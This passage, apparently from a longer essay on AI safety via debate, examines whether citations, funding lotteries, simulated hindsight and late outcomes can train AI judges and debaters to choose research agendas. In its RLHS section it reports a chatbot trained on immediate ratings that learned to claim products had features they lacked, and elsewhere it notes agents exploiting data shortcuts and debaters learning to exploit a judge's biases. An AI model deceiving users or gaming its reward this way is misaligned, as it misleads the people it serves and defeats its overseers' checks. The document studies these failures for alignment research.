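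Mule and colleagues also tried to train models to explain their predictions, by rewarding right answers and a fixed format. One model stopped giving reasons partway through training. When they penalised short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. Another model's explanations shrank to superficial remarks, such as that one idea was "more recent", though the descriptions contained no dates. Both models were still right more than 70 per cent of the time. A third model, which had first been trained on written explanations, kept giving coherent reasons and was about as accurate.

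A reward for correct predictions can improve a model's predictions while its arguments get worse. This is a serious problem for training debaters, because the judge reads their arguments, whereas a forecaster only has to be right.

### What the labels measure

A paper's citations depend on its merit, but also on its topic, its authors' fame and how easily others can use it. Earlier success also attracts attention to later work (the Matthew effect). Tong and colleagues tested whether fame was the main explanation for the judge's gains from training by comparing papers linked to the same computer scientist, from the same three months and subfield. Training still improved the judge's accuracy by at least eight points, so the judge learned more than whose papers people cite. However, this control can't remove the advantage of having more computing power or a better-funded team.

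The judge also predicted outcomes it hadn't trained on. It picked the paper with the higher review scores 88.5 per cent of the time, and the one with more online attention 86.3 per cent. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that its judgement generalises, though we would also expect these results if the judge had learned which abstracts impress people. The review test used papers from the top and bottom tenth of scores, which makes it easier than the citation test, so the results don't show that the judge predicts review scores better than citations. But reviewers' scores are immediate verdicts, and the judge seems to have learned much the same preferences from a reward that was meant to replace such verdicts.

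Labels that record only which option did better also leave out by how much, so a judge can predict them accurately and still give bad advice. In the earlier example, the long shot A is the better choice, but the safer B does better in 54 per cent of cases and worse in 10 per cent. A dataset built from clear differences would drop the other 36 per cent as ties. A judge that always recommended B, the worse direction, would then be right in 54 ÷ 64, or 84 per cent, of the cases left. That is slightly better than Tong and colleagues' best judge.

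Using the number of citations only partly solves this. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a reward for an AI reviewer that rates papers from 1 to 10:

R = 10 − 1.8 × |rating − target| + bonus

The target is the paper's later citations divided by five, up to a maximum of 10, and the reviewer gets a 4-point bonus for giving a paper with more than 150 citations a rating of at least 7. The bonus gives the reviewer a reason to look for very successful papers. But a rating of 10 earns the same 14 points whether the paper collects 151 citations or 100,000, so the reward doesn't distinguish the largest hits from other papers above the threshold. The cap limits the influence of such outliers, and removing it would make the reward much noisier.

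All of these labels come from work that somebody finished and made public, so they have the selective-labels problem. They also don't measure counterfactual impact. For example, a judge trained on citations would learn to prefer Irvine's paper in the race between Irvine and Leiden over a protein structure, although Irvine's work made the structure public only about nine weeks sooner.

### When the model already knows the answer

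A test on past decisions is fair only if the model has no information about how they turned out. The simplest source of that information is the model's original training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking's training data probably included a lot about the famous papers among Tong and colleagues' 1,000 test pairs, so the model's score of 81.6 per cent may partly reflect memory.

Companies often don't disclose when a model's training data end, so Tong and colleagues used the model's release date instead, because a paper published later can't have been in the training data. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 81.4 per cent on 194 pairs from after its release, compared with 83.4 per cent on pairs from before. Memory therefore explains little of the trained judge's success. *IdeaTaste* supports this conclusion, since the models trained before 2026 matched more of the ideas in that year's papers than the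 models that might have read the papers.

Tests that score a model against later research can easily get the dates wrong. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a model write research ideas as if it were June 2023 and scored them by how well they matched influential papers from the next 30 months. The model's knowledge ran to December 2023, so it may have read some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. This six-month overlap makes the test less reliable, though Jiang treats it as a safety margin.

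The leak weakens Jiang's main comparison less, since both sets of ideas came from the same model. One set drew on a search of earlier papers and the other didn't. A language-model grader rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but the set that used the search scored 2.5 times as high against later papers. Within that set, the ideas that the grader considered most novel tended to match later work slightly less well. This is some evidence against relying on immediate verdicts. However, an idea scores zero if nobody pursued it, however good it was, and Jiang concedes that the measure rewards conformity.

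Models that search the literature can also find the published result instead of predicting it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model to predict which of two AI methods would do better on a set of benchmarks. To prevent this, they let the model retrieve only papers from before June 2024, its knowledge cutoff, and every test pair included at least one method published after that date.

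A subtler leak comes from the training labels. Kale and colleagues collected all their citation counts in March 2026, then split each year's papers between training and testing. A model can learn from some of the 2017 papers that work on transformers was cited extremely often, and apply this to other 2017 papers. Even if it has never seen the test papers, it is using knowledge that no funder had in 2017. Mule and colleagues' main test has a similar weakness, because they split the methods from each period between training and testing. This may partly explain why accuracy fell so far on later papers, though those papers also came from other fields.

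Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, show how to prevent this. To train a model as if it were 2021, they use a label only if someone could have known it by then:

year of publication + length of the citation window ≤ 2021

A paper from early 2016 can contribute five years of citations, while one from 2019 can contribute only its first year or two. The resulting model's ranking of papers from early 2021 had a correlation of 0.62 with their citations over the following five years. Later information could still have influenced this ranking, because the software that converts each abstract into numbers relies on a language model newer than 2021.

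The rule also brings back some of the delay that the method was supposed to remove. Complete five-year labels exist only for papers that are at least five years old, so a model that predicts next year's research has to learn from those papers or settle for shorter windows. Testing has the same problem. In their safest test, Tong and colleagues counted citations only about seven to eleven months after the papers came out. If the outcomes that matter take 15 years, a model released in 2026 can't be tested on them before 2041 without some risk of leaks.

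### From comparing papers to choosing agendas

Predicting which of two finished papers was cited more is a different task from deciding which research agenda to fund. Abstracts describe what researchers found, but a funder has to judge proposals, which describe what researchers hope to find. The paired papers come from the same subfield, but a laboratory may have to choose between approaches that have little in common. Comparing two existing papers also can't show a funder what its money would change.

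Still, there is some evidence that models can learn to predict results before anyone has them. Wen and colleagues report 77 per cent accuracy on published methods. On a harder set of 45 pairs, their system was right 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 48.9 per cent for the majority vote of five experts.

In their most relevant test, the system predicted whether unpublished ideas for prompting language models would beat the standard method. Researchers had tried every idea, so the data included the failures that journals usually don't publish. The system was right in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6 per cent. Random guessing would do at least this well about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The projects were also small, with measurable results, and the test did not cover whether an idea would be important.

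There is less evidence on choices between directions. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports a benchmark on which 14 models chose between paths at forks in a task. On research forks they averaged about 51 per cent, roughly the same as guessing. The 14 included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than the model that did so well on citations. One or two models may have done well despite the low average, and none of the 14 had trained on citations for this purpose. Still, the result suggests that a model can be good at comparing papers and poor at choosing what to do next.

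*TasteVal* scored models on results that didn't exist when they made their choices. However, it gave them the research problem, even though its own definition of research taste includes picking the problem. Trehan and Chopra did ask models to pick the next direction, but their test doesn't include outcomes. A high score on their test can also be misleading, because in 80 per cent of the pairs, the direction that the authors recommended was worded more like the project description than the alternative was. Always picking the more similar text would have beaten all eight models they tested.

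None of these studies shows that training on citations or leaderboards makes a model better at choosing research agendas, and none of them trains debaters. In each one, a model reads the options and then answers, with no opponent to point out what it missed.

A laboratory could reward debaters based on recorded outcomes, but it would have to be careful about who chooses the sides. If Alice picks which of two old proposals to defend and earns a reward when that proposal turned out better, she can learn to pick well. If the laboratory assigns her a side, the recorded outcome fixes her reward before she says anything. She earns the same reward for a careful argument as for a dishonest one, so training can't teach her which to prefer.

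To train the arguments themselves, the laboratory would have to reward debaters for their effect on the judge. For instance, it could reward Bob when his criticism moves the judge towards the recorded outcome, though he was slow to learn this even in mathematics, where it had reference answers. If citations replaced those answers, he would be learning to move the judge towards whichever proposal became more popular.

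## Can late and partial outcomes correct a debater trained on verdicts?

A laboratory can train debaters on verdicts and use the few outcomes it gets to find and correct the judge's mistakes. It could do this in several ways, each relying on a different assumption.

### Drawing lots

When a judge can barely tell which of two directions is better, the laboratory can choose which to fund at random and record the probability each had of being chosen. Because the choice is random, talent and reputation can't influence both the choice and the result.

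Some research funders already do this. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that estimates each proposal's rank with a margin of uncertainty and enters the proposal in a lottery if that margin overlaps the funding line. The British Academy draws the winners of its small grants at random from the applications that pass a quality threshold. In one recent round, it made 212 awards from 1,200 applications (British Academy, 2025). If about 60 per cent passed the threshold, as in the earlier rounds described in Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, each of the roughly 720 applications in the draw had about a 29 per cent chance of an award.

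With the probabilities on record, the laboratory can estimate how a different policy would have done. The standard method is inverse-propensity weighting:

estimated value = (1/N) × sum of Y ÷ p

Here N is the number of decisions, Y is the result and p is the laboratory's probability of choosing the option it chose. The sum covers only the decisions in which the draw matched the choice of the policy under study. A result that had a one-in-five chance of appearing counts five times, because it stands in for similar cases in which the draw selected a different option.

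Suppose a laboratory wants to know what it would have gained by always funding the riskier of two options. It has made 20 choices. In ten of them the judge liked the riskier option, and the laboratory funded it with probability 0.8. In the other ten it did so with probability 0.2. The riskier options that the judge liked are worth 10 units on average and the others 2, so the true average is 6. The laboratory funds eight of the first kind and two of the second, and their plain average is 8.4. Weighting corrects this:

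(8 × 10 ÷ 0.8 + 2 × 2 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 20 = 6

*Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) explains that such an estimate is right on average for any policy, provided that every option had some chance of being selected. A lottery that only breaks ties doesn't meet this condition, because directions that the judge firmly rejects have no chance. A systematic bias would do the most damage for those directions. To learn about them, the laboratory would have to fund some of them anyway. If it did so in 10 per cent of its decisions, and they really were worse by 4 units, it would lose an average of 0.4 units per decision.

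Small probabilities also make the estimate very noisy. If the laboratory funds the long shot A from the earlier example with probability p and the safer B otherwise, each decision contributes to the estimated difference with a variance of

1,000 ÷ p + 60 ÷ (1 − p) − 16

where 1,000 (0.10 × 100²) and 60 (0.60 × 10²) are the average squared values of A and B, and 16 is the square of the true difference. The variance is about 2,100 if p is 0.5 and about 10,050 if p is 0.1. Detecting the difference of 4 units with 80 per cent power would take roughly 1,030 decisions in the first case and 4,930 in the second. A common variant divides by the total of the weights instead of by N, which lowers the first figure to about 900.

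In a debate, the laboratory could set each direction's chance of being chosen to its share of the votes, so that a 6–2 split gives Alice's direction a 75 per cent chance. A small change in the votes should not cause a large jump in that chance. If it did, debaters would quickly learn which votes mattered most. Existing lotteries usually fund the top group outright, reject the bottom group and give everyone in between the same chance. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) found that, under such rules, changing one review by one point can change an applicant's chance of funding by more than 0.3.

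### When the field reacts

The method also assumes that one choice doesn't affect the results of the others. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) lists this among the conditions for estimating where refugees would do best, but laboratories rarely meet it. Suppose two equally good teams would each produce 5 units of output. A lottery gives one of them a grant, which it uses to hire a researcher away from the other. The winner now produces 6 units and the loser 4. Comparing them suggests the grant added 2 units, although total output hasn't changed.

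Using a lottery can change which proposals are submitted. Research Information reports that applications to the British Academy's scheme rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 after it introduced one, so results from before and after may not be comparable.

So far, we have learned little from lotteries about which research to fund. New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding some grants by lottery among shortlisted applicants in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but the data were compatible with 0.67 to 1.39 times as many. For citations, the ratio was 1.06, with a range from 0.79 to 1.43. The study fairly tested how a grant affects a researcher's output, but it didn't compare research directions,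 and a few years is too short for most of their effects to appear.

Old lotteries also can't evaluate a debater that recommends something new. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found a similar problem when they used one language model's recorded answers to estimate the quality of other models' answers. Even with stabilised weights, the method ranked pairs of models correctly only 47 per cent of the time, because the first model rarely wrote the kind of answer the others would have. A laboratory's records have the same gap if nobody has proposed the new direction before.

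### Simulating the consequences

Another approach is to show the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a verdict. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this with chatbots that advise shoppers. The shopper can't see a product's features and has to ask the chatbot about them. The usual training method rewards the chatbot for the rating it gets at the end of the conversation. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, things happen in this order:

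1. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the shopper finding out that the television lacks the required resolution.
3. The shopper then says which of two chatbots gave better service, and training uses that preference.

With immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while their real benefit fell. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. They gave a score of −1 for a purchase that failed the shopper's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

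| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so they didn't reveal which chatbot was misleading people. The simulation helps because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. Even if the simulator makes mistakes, the chatbot can't gain by giving the shopper false hopes.

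This property would be valuable in a debate over research, where Alice might promise results that nobody can check yet. But it doesn't protect the laboratory if Alice also chooses which direction to defend, because she can learn to pick directions that the simulator overrates. The simulator's mistakes also matter more in research than in shopping, which is easy to simulate because a table lists each product's true features. Nobody has such a table for a research agenda, so the simulator would have to forecast. If it put A's chance of success at 5 per cent instead of 10, A's expected value would fall from 10 units to 5, and B would look better however many times the laboratory ran the simulation.

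Current evidence on such forecasts is discouraging. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79 per cent of the time. It was right only 49 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, when asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date. Its date forecasts were also 9.5 months too late on average. Newer models may do better, and the test was harsh because many of the false descriptions were slightly altered versions of real findings. Still, a simulator needs to judge whether a direction will work, and these models did worst at that.

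Forecasts of what a whole field will study next are hard even to score. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had models propose five ideas at a time and checked whether papers from the next few months matched any of them. In the best set-up for each model, the small Qwen2.5-7B got at least one match 95 per cent of the time, while the larger GPT-4.1 did so 76 per cent of the time. But the Qwen models' ideas were broader, and broad ideas match more papers.

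Jin and colleagues built the closest thing to a simulated research world. They can run copies that differ in only one respect and compare two choices directly within the simulation, which no real laboratory can do. However, their simulated scientists choose from a fixed list of 53 directions and submit real papers retrieved from an archive. The simulation can show how a funding rule changes careers or the mix of topics, but it contains only discoveries that people have already made.

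### Trying both directions

Some research is now cheap enough for a laboratory to pursue both sides of a debate and see which does better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents different research directions on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000, or $2,000 per direction. At that price, trying both sides of 1,000 debates would cost about $4 million, which a large AI company could afford.

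Many directions succeeded even though the researchers had expected them to fail. If those researchers had judged a debate about these directions, they would probably have rewarded the wrong side, and the experiment would have corrected their verdict within a week. But the agents shared findings and code, so each direction's score partly depended on the others. A laboratory that wanted to compare directions would have to keep the agents apart. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also exploited shortcuts in the data, such as by noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct.

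In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended this to ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a small model and received benchmark scores. In all ten cases, their top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark they hadn't seen. Thirty runs that started from experienced researchers' ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. A question like "Which of these two methods will reduce flattery more?" therefore has an answer within two days, and a debater could train on thousands of such questions.

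This works when the research happens entirely on computers, a program can score the result, and small-scale results carry over to larger scales. Many training methods qualify, as do the proofs and software rewrites described earlier. It won't work for a clinical trial, for a model so large that one attempt uses most of the laboratory's computers, or for an agenda whose value depends on whether other scientists take it up.

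For slow decisions, the laboratory would have to assume that skill at quick ones carries over. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this directly without a way to grade the slow decisions. As a partial solution, Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests training a model on easy tasks, testing it on harder ones that people can still grade, and using the result to predict how it will do on tasks they can't. A laboratory could train debaters on choices that resolve in two days and test them on choices that take two months and then two years. That would be much better than assuming the skill carries over, but quick and slow decisions differ in more than length, because the quick decisions in benchmarks, including *TasteVal*, leave out the choice of goal.

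### Using late outcomes to correct the judge

Late outcomes may be more useful for correcting the judge than for rewarding the debaters. Twenty outcomes are far too few to train a large model, but they might be enough to estimate one number, such as how much the judge underrates risky directions.

Landesberg and Narayan show how to do this when a better measure is expensive but not late. Using a small sample scored both ways, they fit a curve that predicts the better measure from a cheap judge's scores. For each new system, they check on another small sample whether the predictions are right on average, and if not, they refit the curve or decline to report a value. On 4,961 prompts, with the better measure available for only 5 per cent, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99 per cent of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. The check also caught a deliberately unhelpful system that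 the curve had overrated. However, the better measure was the opinion of a stronger model, GPT-5, so the study tested one kind of verdict against another.

Checking each new system is the hard part for research directions, because the laboratory will have replaced its debaters many times before it can finish checking them. It can learn something earlier from directions that succeed quickly, as long as it doesn't count unfinished ones as failures. Online advertisers have a milder version of this problem, because customers may buy a product days after clicking on an ad.

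The usual solution is to estimate how many of the eventual successes should have appeared by now. Suppose a laboratory funded 100 directions five years ago and six have succeeded. If 40 per cent of successes usually arrive within five years, the laboratory should expect

6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

successes in the end. Treating the other 94 directions as failures would teach the judge that the success rate is 6 per cent. But the 40 per cent has to come from older projects. If ambitious directions take longer and only 20 per cent of their successes arrive within five years, the right estimate for them is 30. A laboratory that used one figure for everything would train its judge to prefer fast research.

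The laboratory then has to decide how far to trust the outcomes over the judge. If the judge's errors are typically about b units, and outcomes from n decisions have a variance of s² per decision, the best weight to put on the outcomes is roughly

b² ÷ (b² + s² ÷ n)

The earlier judge underrates A by 5 units and so always picks B. If errors of this size are typical, b = 5. If the laboratory also funds A and B equally often, choosing at random, s² is about 1,850.

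| Decisions with known outcomes | Weight on the outcomes | Typical error after correction | Chance of favouring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0 | 0% |
| 20 | 21% | 4.4 | 50% |
| 100 | 57% | 3.3 | 77% |

Twenty outcomes are enough to stop the judge from picking the worse direction every time, though not enough to make it reliable. Using them to correct the judge is much better than using them to reward the debaters directly. But the correction depends on the judge making the same mistake throughout, and debaters will look for new ones. Correcting the judge's dislike of risk might teach Alice to describe every direction as risky.

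### Outcomes that are unsafe to wait for

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and waiting for some of its outcomes is dangerous. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but it might kill them. An experiment in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. A company that wants more capable AI can get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback from benchmarks and eventually from profits. Griffin worries that alignment may have no comparable source of feedback, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the training.

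Bowkis and colleagues build on this argument. Science has often recovered from bad collective judgement because later experiments exposed the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. In alignment, the first clear sign of a mistake might be a dangerous system that people are already using. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks that AI would have to get right without later experiments to correct it, because steering requires judging whether each direction is worthwhile and whether the directions together cover enough ground.

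They also doubt that debate in its present form would solve the problem. Checking one step can settle a deductive argument, but the case for a research direction usually rests on many uncertain findings that share assumptions. So ten papers that depend on the same mistaken theory may provide little more evidence than one.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He separates research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs from conceptual research, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He expects AI to automate the first kind sooner, and wants to use a great deal of that automated research to improve how people evaluate the second. For example, AI researchers could test whether debate helps physicists who don't know string theory to reproduce recent results that the debaters haven't seen. He concedes that training on long-term results is slow and yields few examples,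 and that some major conceptual advances might have to come first.

Chen and colleagues' results support the first half of this plan. Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that a benchmark, not a fallible person, decided whether each method worked. But people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and deciding what to measure is one of the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues consider hardest to supervise. The finding that agents didn't need human directions also applies only once somebody has set the target.

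The two sides are closer on what to do next. Bowkis and colleagues want to test oversight methods on research completed after a model's training data ended, much like Carlsmith's string theory test. This would show whether debate helps a judge reach answers that experts already have. It would be less useful for learning how to choose agendas, because it would cover only projects that somebody decided to fund.
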